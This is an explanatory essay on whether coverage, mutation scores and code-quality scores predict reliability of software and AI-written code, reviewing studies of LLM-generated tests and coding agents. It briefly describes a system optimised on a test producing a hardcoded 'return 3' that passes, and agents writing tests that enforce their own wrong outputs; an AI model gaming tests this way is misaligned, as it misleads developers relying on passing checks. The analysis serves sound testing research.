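# Are code-quality scores and test coverage valid evidence that an AI system is reliable?

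## What the metrics measure and what reliability means

Software reliability is the probability that a program works without failure for a stated period, or a stated number of tasks, under stated conditions of use. Nobody can observe it before the program is in use, so developers rely on numbers they can get earlier from the code or its tests, such as how much of the code the tests execute, how many tests pass, and how many warnings an automatic checker raises. These are called internal quality metrics because they measure the product itself. AI models now write a large share of new code, and some work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools such as a shell or a browser. Developers often cite the same numbers as grounds for trusting these systems. Each number is then a proxy, a measure used in place of the quantity they care about.

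The short Python function below returns the average of a list of numbers and has one test. This example shows how much a proxy can differ from what it is meant to measure.

```python
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)

assert average([2, 4]) == 3
```

The test passes and executes the function's only statement, so the developer can report 100% statement coverage. But the function crashes on an empty list because it divides zero by zero.

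### The metrics

The table lists the usual metrics and their values for `average` and its single test. A static analyser is a program that checks source code for possible problems without running it.

| Metric | What it records | `average` with one test |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Share of executable statements that the tests run | 100% |
| Branch coverage | Share of the outcomes of decisions that the tests take, such as both sides of an `if` | 100%, as there are no decisions to miss |
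| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Share of the conditions inside decisions that the tests show to change the outcome on their own | 100%, for the same reason |
| Mutation score | Share of small, deliberately inserted faults that make at least one test fail | 83% (five of six) |
| Test pass rate | Share of tests that pass | 100% |
| Code-quality score | Summary of static properties such as complexity, duplication and analyser warnings | Near the top of most scales |

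MC/DC requires tests that show each condition changing the result by itself. Suppose an alarm should sound if a door is open and the engine is running. Testing with the door open and then shut, with the engine running both times, gives full branch coverage, but a faulty program that ignored the engine would pass both tests. MC/DC also requires a test with the door open and the engine off, to check the engine's effect. A decision with *n* conditions needs as few as *n* + 1 such tests, whereas testing every combination would take 2ⁿ.

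To calculate the mutation score, we replace the division sign in `average` with each of Python's six other arithmetic operators in turn. On [2, 4], the altered versions return 8, 4, 12, 3, 0 and 36. Only whole-number division still gives 3, so the test fails on five of the six versions. A second test, on [1, 2], fails on the remaining version and raises the score to 100%, but the function still crashes on an empty list.

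Without the comparison with 3, the original test would only call the function. Statement coverage would stay at 100%, but the mutation score would drop to zero because the test would no longer check whether the output is right. Whatever is used to make that check is called the test oracle, and it is usually the assertions in a test. Pass rates depend entirely on the oracle, which coverage doesn't take into account. This includes pass@1, the usual pass rate in research on AI-written code, which is the share of programming problems for which a model's first solution passes all the tests.

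None of the metrics reflects the crash, because the crash comes from missing code and the metrics measure only the code that is present. Fixing it improves the program but worsens all three metrics. Adding a guard that returns `None` for an empty list gives the function three statements and one decision. The original test now runs two of the three statements and takes one of the two branches, so statement coverage falls to 67% and branch coverage to 50%. Cyclomatic complexity, which for a simple function is one plus the number of decisions, rises from 1 to 2.

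### Faults, failures and the way people use a program

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), which is identical to the current international standard, ISO/IEC 25010:2023, defines reliability as the capability of a product to perform specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period without interruptions and failures. Engineers quantify this capability as a probability.

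The definition depends on the difference between faults and failures. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2000), the final draft of an earlier quality standard, 9126-1, defines a fault as "an incorrect step, process or data definition in a computer program". A failure is wrong behaviour when the program runs. The missing guard in `average` is a fault from the day the developer writes the function, but it causes no failure until a caller passes an empty list. Even then, whether the crash is a failure depends on the requirement. If the documentation promises an error for empty input, the crash may be what the caller expects.

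How often a fault causes a failure depends on the operational profile, which is the set of inputs and conditions a system encounters in use and how often each occurs. Suppose that one call to `average` in 100,000 passes an empty list, and that calls are independent. The chance of 100 calls without a crash is then 99.9%. If the same code, with the same tests and coverage, runs in a dashboard where one call in 50 passes an empty list because no data has arrived yet, the chance is 13%.

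It follows that a program with many faults can be more reliable than a program with one. Let *pᵢ* be the share of tasks that trigger fault *i*. If no task triggers two faults at once, the probability of failure per task is the sum of these shares,

*q* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₖ*,

and the probability of completing *n* independent tasks without failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Take a program with 50 faults, each of which one task in a million triggers. Its *q* is 0.00005, and it completes 100 tasks without failure 99.5% of the time. A second program has a single fault on a path that one task in a hundred follows. Its *q* is 0.01, and the corresponding figure is 37%. The program with one fault fails 200 times as often. A team that removed 49 faults from the other program would do less for its users than a team that removed this one.

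An internal metric may carry some information about *k*, the number of faults, but the *p*'s depend on the users as well as on the code. In a note to its definition of reliability, ISO/IEC wrote in 2000 that software does not wear out and that its failures depend more on how people use it and which options they select than on elapsed time. The 2023 text keeps the remark about wear and adds changes of context to the list of things that limit reliability. A program can therefore become less reliable without any change to its code.

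### The chain from code to use

The 2000 ISO/IEC draft formalises the idea that good properties in the code lead to good behaviour in service. It distinguishes three levels of quality. Internal quality is the quality of the product seen from inside, which assessors typically measure from static properties of the specifications and source code. External quality is the quality of the software when it runs, which testers typically measure in a simulated environment with simulated data. Quality in use is the user's view of how well the product lets particular people reach their goals in a particular setting. An assessor can judge reliability externally, by counting failures during a trial of the running software, or internally, by inspecting the specifications and source code to see how well the design tolerates faults.

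A diagram in the draft has arrows labelled "influences" running from internal quality to external quality and from there to quality in use. According to the text, suitable internal attributes are a prerequisite for the required external behaviour, which is in turn a prerequisite for quality in use. ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2001), the published version of the standard, also contains the causal claim that externally visible qualities "are a result of internal software attributes".

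The current edition has changed the vocabulary more than the idea. According to the foreword of ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), the quality-in-use model has moved to a separate standard, ISO/IEC 25019. An annex, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints in full, now uses the phrase "quality measures on internal properties" and a matching one for external properties. It still describes a chain in which quality measured internally affects quality measured externally, which affects quality in use. In the annex's example, making menus conform to design guidelines helps people operate them, which helps them get their work done.

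The 2000 draft contained cautions that have no counterpart in the 2023 annex. ISO/IEC wrote that the correlation between internal attributes and external measures "is never perfect", and that the effect of any one attribute depends on the context of use. Meeting the internal criteria is usually not enough to ensure that the product meets the external ones. It is generally difficult to design a rigorous theoretical model that strongly links the two. Internal metrics should therefore have predictive validity, meaning that they correlate with some external measure people want to know about.

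Both editions also state that internal properties *determine* what the software is capable of, which seems to conflict with these cautions. Both can be true. The complete text of a program, together with its inputs and the machine it runs on, determines what it will do, but a metric captures very little of that text. For example, the behaviour of `average` on an empty list follows directly from its one line of code, but nobody could work it out from the line's complexity of 1.

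The 2023 standard also includes a table of which product characteristics influence quality in use, and for whom. Reliability influences it both for people who use a system to do their work and for those who maintain it, while maintainability influences it only for maintenance tasks. Code-quality scores are based mainly on complexity, duplication and untidy structure, which are mostly measures of maintainability. By ISO's table, then, these scores are mainly relevant to maintainers. Poor maintainability may also affect end users indirectly, because code that is hard to change will probably acquire more faults as people change it, but that effect concerns future versions and doesn't show how the present one behaves.

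Test pass rates are external measures in this scheme because obtaining them requires running the code. (The term "internal quality metric" is broader than ISO's usage because it includes numbers from tests.) Coverage is a hybrid because it counts static elements of the code but also requires running it. Neither measures the product in use. A pass rate of 99% would mean that 99% of users' tasks succeed only if the test inputs were drawn from the operational profile and the oracles were right. Developers seldom choose tests that way. They pick boundary cases and past bugs because these are good for finding faults, but the resulting pass rate can't be used to estimate how often users will encounter one.

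### Three things called an AI system's reliability

A claim about reliability must specify what the system includes. In an ISO/IEC example, the system that aircraft passengers depend on includes the crew, the airframe and the flight-control computer, while the system that the crew depends on is the airframe and the computer. It is easier to leave this unclear with AI, because "the reliability of the AI system" can refer to the code that an AI writes, the ordinary software around a model, or the behaviour of the model or agent itself.

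Once a developer has merged AI-written code, it is ordinary software, so all the metrics in the table apply to it and its reliability has the usual meaning. But researchers have hardly measured that reliability. Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026) reviewed 24 empirical studies in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*. Eighteen assessed functional correctness, thirteen assessed security and twelve assessed maintainability. The maintainability studies often used static analysis rather than records of maintenance work. Seven studies were grouped under reliability, robustness and consistency, and they mostly recorded runtime errors or whether a model produces consistent code across repeated runs and reworded requests. The rewording experiments provide information about the model but don't measure how often code fails in service.

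*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) covers 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code but excludes reliability because it is "rarely measurable on single-function or single-repository tasks". That seems right, because a benchmark problem has no users and therefore no operational profile or period of service over which to count failures.

The software around a model includes the code that prepares its data, retrieves documents for it, passes its requests to other programs and checks its permissions. Test coverage is as meaningful for this code as for any other, but it doesn't rule out failures in how the parts work together. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current and a technician accepts it, which leads to a wrong action although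 no single component appears to have failed. Separate tests of each component could all pass.

A model's behaviour comes from numerical weights set during training, and the program that runs those weights executes much the same statements whether the answer is right or wrong. Pan and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. A chatbot can make such an error even when all the surrounding code works as written, and no level of statement coverage would reveal that risk.

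For this kind of reliability, Pan and colleagues require a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. The definition has to cover both the result and how an agent reaches it. An agent that completes a task by taking an action it had no authority to take has failed, while one that recognises a gap in its information and hands the case to a person has behaved reliably. The evidence may no longer hold when the developer changes the model, the prompt or a connected tool. Their paper is a perspective that applies established engineering practice to AI through argument and a few cases. It sorts failures differently, into four levels. One level, "technical component failure", includes both wrong predictions and broken data formats. That grouping helps in diagnosing an incident, but anyone asking what test coverage can show has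 to separate the two, because coverage is evidence about the code that handles the formats and hardly any evidence about the predictions.

Developers most often quote benchmark accuracy to describe a model's behaviour. It comes closer to measuring reliability than test coverage does, but it leaves out a good deal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on practice in safety-critical engineering to divide reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and safety, which concerns the consequences of failing. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in consistency. Suppose both succeed in 90% of runs, but the first always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, while the second has a 90% chance of success in each run of every task. If each agent attempts every task eight times, the first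 succeeds in all eight runs on 90% of tasks and the second on 43%. The first is also easier to work with, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

### Four tests of validity

Whether an internal metric is good evidence of reliability is an empirical matter, and it comes down to four questions.

1. Does the metric predict failures?
2. Does it add anything beyond size?
3. Does the relation hold for AI-produced work?
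4. Does it survive optimisation?

The question about prediction corresponds to ISO's demand for predictive validity, which researchers commonly assess with a correlation coefficient, *r*. It runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities move together. At 1, the plotted points lie exactly on a rising straight line; at −1, they lie on a falling one; at 0, there is no straight-line relation. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line through the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.6 accounts for 36% and leaves 64% unaccounted for. Some researchers correlate ranks instead of raw values, using Spearman's or Kendall's coefficient, which also runs from −1 to 1. A coefficient describes a whole group of files or test suites and may be a poor guide to any one of them. It has no units, so it cannot by itself supply a failure rate. Its relevance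 to reliability also depends on whether the researcher correlates the metric with inserted faults, reported bugs or failures in service, and the outcomes that are easy to count tend to be less directly related to reliability.

File size is a confounder, meaning that it influences both complexity and bug count and so produces a correlation between them. Larger files tend to be more complex because they contain more decisions, and they have more bugs because there is more code to get wrong. If, among 100 files, every small file had one bug and every large file had ten, regardless of complexity, the more complex files would still tend to have more bugs because they would tend to be larger.

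| | Simple files | Complex files |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 1 bug each | 40 | 10 |
| Large, 10 bugs each | 10 | 40 |
| Average bugs per file | 2.8 | 8.2 |

Complex files have almost three times as many bugs on average as simple ones, and the correlation between complexity and bugs is 0.6. But among files of the same size, complexity makes no difference, so a team that already knows the line counts learns nothing more about bugs from the complexity score. Test coverage has the same problem, because a suite with more tests usually covers more code and finds more bugs.

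In human work, untidy code and wrong code go together, perhaps because haste or inexperience causes both. This relation may not hold for AI-produced work. A language model has learned from a great deal of tidy code and may write tidily even when its logic is wrong, which would make tidiness a weaker sign of correctness. This is conjecture until somebody measures it. Code metrics are even more doubtful as evidence about the behaviour of a model or agent, because there may be no code whose structure corresponds to that behaviour.

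A developer optimises for a metric by training a system on it or by keeping only the outputs that score well. Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target, and `average` shows how this happens. A function whose entire body is `return 3` passes the developer's test with 100% statement coverage and a complexity of 1. Human programmers would hardly ever write it by accident, so the test is a fair check on human code. But a training process that rewards passing the test gives this function the maximum reward. A held-out test, which the system could not see while it produced the code, would expose the error, because the function returns 3 for [1, 2] instead of 1.5.

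## Whether test coverage and mutation scores predict the bugs that tests catch

A test exposes a fault only if it runs the faulty code (reachability), the program's state then becomes incorrect (infection), the error reaches an output (propagation), and the test oracle detects that the output is wrong (revealability). If any of these steps fails, the test passes despite the fault.

*Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) describes a small Java class that keeps a running total, starting at zero. Its `add` method adds a number to the total, and its `isEven` method returns whether the total is even. The paper's test adds 6 and asserts that the total is even. This test would still pass if the programmer forgot to write the body of `add`, because the total would stay at 0, which is also even. The table compares this test with four variants.

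| What the test does | Methods it runs | What happens to the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts that a new total is even | 67% | `add` never runs | Pass |
| Adds 0, asserts that the total is even | 100% | `add` runs, but the total is right | Pass |
| Adds 6, asserts that the total is even | 100% | The total is wrong, but `isEven` still gives the right answer | Pass |
| Adds 7, calls `isEven`, asserts nothing | 100% | `isEven` gives the wrong answer, but nothing checks it | Pass |
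| Adds 7, asserts that the total is odd | 100% | The assertion notices the wrong answer | Fail |

Four of the tests have full coverage, but only one exposes the fault. Coverage guarantees only the first step in exposing a fault, which is running the faulty code. The other three steps depend on which input the tester chose and what the assertion checks.

A mutation score depends on all four steps. A test "kills" a mutant, which is an altered copy of the program, by failing. It fails only if it runs the altered code, the alteration upsets the state, the error reaches an output and an assertion catches it. But the faults are artificial. A tool makes them by rule, for example by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and some of them change nothing that a test could detect. If `add` subtracted instead of adding, the total after adding 7 would be −7, which is also odd, and no sequence of calls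 to this class could reveal the difference. Such equivalent mutants lower the score without indicating any weakness in the tests, and no tool can identify all of them.

Niedermayr and colleagues looked for methods that tests run but don't check, using a cruder kind of mutation. They deleted the whole logic of one method at a time and reran the tests that use it. If every test still passed, they called the method pseudo-tested. They studied 14 open-source Java projects, six with unit tests and eight with system tests. A unit test checks a small piece of code, while a system test runs much of the program and compares the end result with the expected one. They judged the share of pseudo-tested methods acceptable for unit tests but not for system tests, and concluded that coverage is a valid indicator of effectiveness only for unit tests. The four steps suggest that this is because a system test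 runs many lines, but an error in one of them may have to pass through much of the program before it affects the end result.

Tests can run much more code than they check. In *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*, Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues (2026) studied popular JavaScript projects that use snapshot tests, which save a program's output the first time they run and fail if a later output differs. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, including the ordinary ones, the median statement coverage was 86.7% and the median mutation score was 36.5%. Some of the surviving mutants were probably equivalent to the original code, and others were in code that no test runs. Even so, the typical suite seems to have run a good deal of code in which it would have missed a fault.

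### Tests that people write

Suite size can confound any correlation between coverage and fault detection. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tried to separate the effects of size and coverage. They made 31,000 test suites by randomly sampling the developers' tests for five open-source Java systems of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. For each system, they drew 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on. They then measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

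They calculated that share in two ways. The raw score is the number of mutants killed divided by the number in the whole program, excluding those the researchers took to be equivalent. The normalised score is the number killed divided by the number in code that the suite runs. A suite can't kill a mutant it never runs, so the raw score is bound to rise somewhat with coverage. The normalised score therefore better shows whether suites with high coverage also check their code more thoroughly.

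When suite size was ignored, coverage looked like an excellent predictor of the raw score, with a Kendall's coefficient between 0.79 and 0.95 in all five systems. For the normalised score, the coefficient was between 0.50 and 0.84 in four systems. In the fifth, a database called HSQLDB, it was −0.35, so suites with higher coverage tended to kill a smaller share of the mutants they ran.

Comparing only suites with the same number of tests always lowered the correlation. In Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. In Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, the correlation with the raw score fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. In general, the correlation was low (below 0.4) with the normalised score and moderate (0.4 to 0.7) with the raw score. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted no better. Statement coverage, decision coverage and a measure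 related to MC/DC were almost interchangeable, which led Inozemtseva and Holmes to doubt the value of aviation's MC/DC requirement.

Raising coverage can still be worthwhile, because developers usually do it by adding tests, and the larger suites killed more mutants. But once the number of tests was taken into account, coverage added little to the prediction of how many mutants a suite would kill, and in some systems nothing. The study's design leaves some doubt about this result. The suites were random subsets, whereas a developer who wants higher coverage writes tests for the parts that lack them. Few of the suites reached very high coverage, and some earlier studies had found a relation between coverage and effectiveness only at that level. The researchers also treated every mutant that the full suite missed as equivalent to the original program, which removed up to 35% of a system's mutants.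 Some of these were probably faults that the developers' tests were too weak to catch.

Inozemtseva and Holmes list twelve other studies, most of them on small programs, and eight of these found that at least one kind of coverage was related to fault detection independently of suite size. Gopinath and colleagues (2014), in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, argued that researchers had been comparing suites for the same program, whereas developers usually have one suite and want to know whether it is good. They therefore compared suites across projects, using about 200 that developers had written and others that were automatically generated. Coverage correlated with mutation scores, and statement coverage was the best predictor. Adding suite size didn't improve the statistical model, though Inozemtseva and Holmes point out that size and coverage may be too closely related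 for the model to separate their effects.

The two 2014 results are compatible. Across projects, high coverage may be a sign that a team tests carefully and so probably writes better assertions too. Random subsets of one team's tests all come from the same people, so they vary less in how carefully they were written, and coverage is a weaker sign of that care.

Most of this work measures how many mutants the tests kill, which is useful only if mutants resemble real faults. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real faults in five open-source programs and found a statistically significant correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults, independently of coverage. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) found a weak correlation, but the suites with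 the highest mutation scores detected significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size.

Papadakis's two findings are compatible. A suite either catches a given fault or misses it, and the result depends heavily on the fault. A few extra points of mutation score barely change the chance of catching it, but the difference between a typical suite and one of the best can change that chance noticeably. Mutants are therefore a reasonable guide for improving tests but a poor basis for predicting which faults a suite will catch. They may also give overly optimistic results. Paterson, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2018) reordered test suites to find faults sooner, and reported in *Using controlled numbers of real faults and mutants* that real faults were harder to detect quickly than mutants.

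Bugs reported after release are a more direct measure of reliability than coverage or mutation scores, and the evidence that coverage predicts them is mixed. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (Lima, Rocha and colleagues, 2021) cites 2017 work by Kochhar and colleagues on coverage and post-release bugs as evidence that high coverage alone is not enough to avoid bugs. Niedermayr and colleagues cite a study by Mockus, Nagappan and Dinh-Trong in which problems in the field fell linearly as coverage rose, while testing effort grew exponentially. Both findings can hold, since higher coverage can reduce the number of failures and still leave many.

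Coverage is more informative when it is low. No test can catch a fault in code that it never runs, so an uncovered line is a definite gap. Lima and colleagues found that the tests for 27 long-established Java libraries ran a significantly smaller share of the code for raising and handling errors than of the code as a whole. A line-by-line coverage report shows this difference, which a single percentage for the whole library hides. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find under-tested code and advise against using it as a target.

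### Tests that language models write

People often write tests from a description of what the program should do. A language model usually gets the code and writes tests to match it, so findings about human testers may not apply to its tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) therefore repeated the two main studies, by Inozemtseva and Holmes and by Papadakis and colleagues, with tests from 11 language models.

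The study used 318 methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects that contains the code before and after each repair. Methods were selected only if their buggy version failed at least one of the developers' own tests. Eleven models wrote new tests for these methods, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. The models were current in 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Two of them ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one test suite from the repaired version of every method and another from the buggy version, for a total of 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests. A suite counted as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the repaired version and failed on the buggy one.

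Having the models write test suites from repaired code resembles regression testing, in which tests protect working code against later mistakes. For these suites, Zhao and colleagues examined how coverage and mutation scores correlated with bug detection in three ways. The comparison across models used one data point per setting, pairing its average coverage or mutation score with the share of bugs it detected. The pooled comparison used repeated random samples of 100 methods, with suites from all the models. The third analysis repeated this sampling within each model separately.

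| Average per method | Across models | Across models, 10 tests per suite | All models pooled | Within one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 0.617 | 0.589 | 0.368 | Usually below 0.2 |
| Branch coverage | 0.861 | 0.858 | 0.385 | Usually below 0.2 |
| Modified condition coverage | 0.573 | 0.587 | 0.379 | Usually below 0.2 |
| Raw mutation score | 0.863 | 0.833 | 0.475 | Below 0.4 |
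| Normalised mutation score | 0.493 (not significant) | 0.532 (not significant) | 0.511 | Below 0.4 |

Across models, branch coverage and the raw mutation score each account for about 74% of the variation in the share of bugs detected. Within a single model, a correlation of 0.2 would account for only 4%.

Suite size mattered much less than it had for human-written tests. Limiting every suite to ten tests hardly changed the correlations across models, and models that wrote more tests didn't reliably kill more mutants. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the suites were made. When a researcher draws tests at random from a whole project, a larger sample catches more faults simply because it reaches more of the project. When a model writes a suite for one method, the suite's size probably reflects how much behaviour there is to check.

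The strong correlations call for some caution because they come from only 13 points. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.96 for branch coverage. The points are also not fully independent, since several models share a developer and two appear twice. The results also depend on the choice of average. When the researchers counted branches over all the methods together, which gives long methods more weight, the correlation for branch coverage fell to 0.542 and was no longer significant. The correlation for the raw mutation score fell to 0.622 but remained significant.

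Even if the figure of 0.861 is accurate, a developer can't use it to certify a particular suite. Suppose that model A's suites average 90% branch coverage and catch 60% of bugs, that model B's average 80% and catch 40%, and that within each model, coverage has no bearing on whether a suite catches its bug. Coverage then ranks the two models correctly. But a suite from model B has a 40% chance of catching its bug whether its coverage is 65% or 95%, and a suite from model A has only a 60% chance, whatever its coverage.

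This is because averaging over 318 methods smooths out most of the luck in whether a suite includes the right input. The remaining differences come mainly from the models' skill, and a more skilful model tends both to reach more of the code and to write better assertions. A single suite's ability to catch bugs still depends on that luck. A team choosing a model to write regression tests therefore has some reason to compare average branch coverage, but much less reason to rely on one suite's coverage when deciding whether to release the code it tests.

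### When the code is already wrong

But when the models wrote their tests from buggy code, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection in every comparison, including the one across models. For new code, this case matters more, because nobody yet knows whether the code is right.

Zhao and colleagues didn't calculate mutation scores for these suites because mutation testing has to start from tests that all pass. A test that exposes the bug fails on the buggy code, so the tester would have to remove that test first. The score would then measure only the tests that had missed the bug.

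One of their examples shows how a model can miss a bug in code it has been given. The method `StringUtils.equals`, from the Apache Commons Lang library, should return true when two pieces of text contain the same characters. This was the buggy version:

```java
public static boolean equals(CharSequence cs1, CharSequence cs2) {
    if (cs1 == cs2)
        return true;
    if (cs1 == null || cs2 == null) return false;
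    return cs1.equals(cs2);
}
```

The last line works for two `String` values, but Java never treats a `String` as equal to a `StringBuilder`, another type that holds text, even if both contain "abc". The repaired version compares the characters when the types differ. The researchers gave each version to the same model with the same prompt template, and it wrote these two assertions.

```java
// From the repaired version
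assertTrue(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));

// From the buggy version
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

The model chose the same bug-revealing input both times. For the buggy version, however, its test used the code's incorrect output as the expected result. The test runs the faulty line, the comparison gives the wrong result, and the error reaches the output, so the first three steps succeed. The fourth fails because the oracle is wrong.

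Neither metric would reveal the problem. On the buggy method, both assertions run the same code and so give the same coverage. Two more tests, one that passes the same object twice and one that passes a null value, would bring statement and branch coverage to 100%. The wrong assertion would even raise the mutation score. If a tool changed the last line to `return true`, the test would fail and kill the mutant, even though the mutant gives the right answer for this input. When a developer later fixes the method, the same test will fail and make the fix look like a new mistake.

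A mutation score measures how well the tests detect changes from the program's present behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct. Snapshot tests have the same limitation because they compare new output with old, and older test generators that work only from the code share it. Fujita and colleagues mention one such generator, EvoSuite, which reached 71% branch coverage and a mutation score of 53% on average over 25 Java classes. They also cite a controlled study in which such tools did not measurably increase the number of bugs that developers found.

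A language model can do better than this because it can sometimes infer a method's purpose from other clues. Zhao and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues, who found that models given buggy code wrote some tests that exposed its bugs, though far fewer than when given correct code, and Hossain and colleagues, who found that documentation helps a model infer the intended behaviour. But of the 16 earlier evaluations of test-writing models that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, only Huang's used buggy code as input. The others mostly reported coverage and how many tests compiled or passed, which gives little idea of how well a model's tests would find bugs in unproven code.

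### Agents that write both the code and the tests

A coding agent that tests its own work is in much the same position as the model with the buggy `equals` method. It may be worse off, because the misunderstanding that caused the fault can also shape the test. Suppose the requirements say that a shop deducts a discount after adding tax, but the agent thinks the discount comes first. It may write code that deducts the discount before adding tax and a test that expects the resulting price. The test would pass, and neither full coverage nor a perfect mutation score would reveal the mistake.

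Once somebody has confirmed that the code is right, the tests can still help catch bugs introduced by later changes. Zhao and colleagues found coverage and mutation scores informative in that setting. The tests' value as evidence about the original code depends on whether a person worked out the expected values from the requirements, independently of the code, or the agent copied them from the program's output.

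Meta's TestGen-LLM, which the company described in 2024, is an early industrial system that uses a model to write tests for existing code. It ran each test through automatic checks before recommending it to engineers. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of industrial evidence, reports that in an evaluation at Instagram, 75% of the system's test cases built correctly, 57% passed reliably and 25% increased coverage. At later events where engineers across Meta worked on tests, the system improved 11.5% of the classes they applied it to, and they accepted 73% of its recommendations.

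These checks save engineers time by removing broken and redundant tests. But a filter that keeps only passing tests also discards any test that fails because the existing code is wrong. Such a filter suits regression testing, where the team already trusts the code, and is a poor way to look for bugs in code that an agent has just written. None of these percentages measures bug detection. The rate at which engineers accept tests comes closest because a person has looked at each one, but acceptance doesn't establish that a test would catch a bug.

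More recent agents decide whether to write tests, and they differ widely. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent solves an issue if its code change passes the benchmark's own tests, though passing them doesn't guarantee a correct solution. Six models that led the benchmark's leaderboard in December 2025 each attempted all 500 issues. Their prompt recommended testing edge cases but left the details to the model. The table shows the number of assertions and prints (statements that display a value from the running program) per solved issue, for runs in which the agent wrote test files.

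| Model | Issues solved | Runs with new test files | Assertions | Prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 5.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | Too few files | Too few files |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 2.9 | 19.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 7.4 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 3.6 | 15.9 |

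GPT-5.2 almost never wrote test files but solved nearly as many issues as the top model, while the two models that wrote them most often solved considerably fewer. In runs where agents wrote new test files, they ran those files more often on issues they failed to solve (6.45 times on average) than on issues they solved (4.82), probably because harder problems led to more attempts.

The files also contained about five prints for every assertion. Printing a value runs the code that produces it, which adds to coverage, but the agent has to read the value and judge whether it is right. This can help the agent find a mistake while it works. However, a print won't fail if somebody breaks the code later, and a reviewer who sees only the coverage can't tell that the checks are missing. More than half of the assertions checked for an exact value. Such an assertion is a strong check if the agent knew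 the right answer, but otherwise it enforces a wrong answer, as happened with `equals`.

Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions for four of the models. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write new test files and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to. GPT-5.2 began writing tests on 93.2% of the issues and solved 359 of the 500, the same number as before, though it failed on 27 issues it had previously solved and solved 27 others. Gemini 3 Pro solved 5 fewer issues when asked for tests. Without new tests, Kimi solved 13 fewer and DeepSeek 9 fewer. None of these differences was statistically significant. Kimi also used 49.0% less input text, and DeepSeek 32.9% less.

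Agents' tests may still help somewhat, because the 95% confidence interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Each model attempted each issue only once under each set of instructions, and some of the original runs used a different version of the agent software. Agents without new test files could also still run the project's existing tests or try out a few lines of code. But if writing tests made a large difference to whether these agents solved an issue, the difference should have been visible over 500 issues. The number of tests an agent has written for its own change is therefore weak evidence that the change is correct.

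## Whether code-quality scores predict defects

A code-quality score doesn't depend on tests, so a wrong assertion in a test can't distort it. But people and models can write incorrect code as neatly as correct code, so only data can show whether the score is related to faults.

### How tools compute the scores

This Python function decides whether a year is a leap year.

```python
def is_leap(year):
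    if year % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Its cyclomatic complexity is 3, which is one plus the two `if` statements. Some tools also count each `and` and `or`. If a programmer put the whole rule into one line, `return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`, the complexity would be 3 in those tools and 1 in the others.

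The Maintainability Index combines complexity with two measures of size. In a common version, it is

MI = (171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 *G* − 16.2 ln *L*) × 100 / 171,

where *G* is the cyclomatic complexity, *L* is the number of lines and a negative result counts as zero. *V* is the Halstead volume, the number of operators and operands in the code multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of how many different ones there are. If keywords count as operators and punctuation is left out, the body of `is_leap` has 22 operators and operands, 11 of them different, so *V* is 22 × log₂ 11, or about 76. With *G* = 3 and *L* = 6, the index is 69.

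The index mostly measures size. Doubling a function's length doubles or nearly doubles both *L* and *V*, which lowers the index by about 9 points even if the new lines contain no decisions. Lowering it as much through complexity alone would take about 64 extra decisions.

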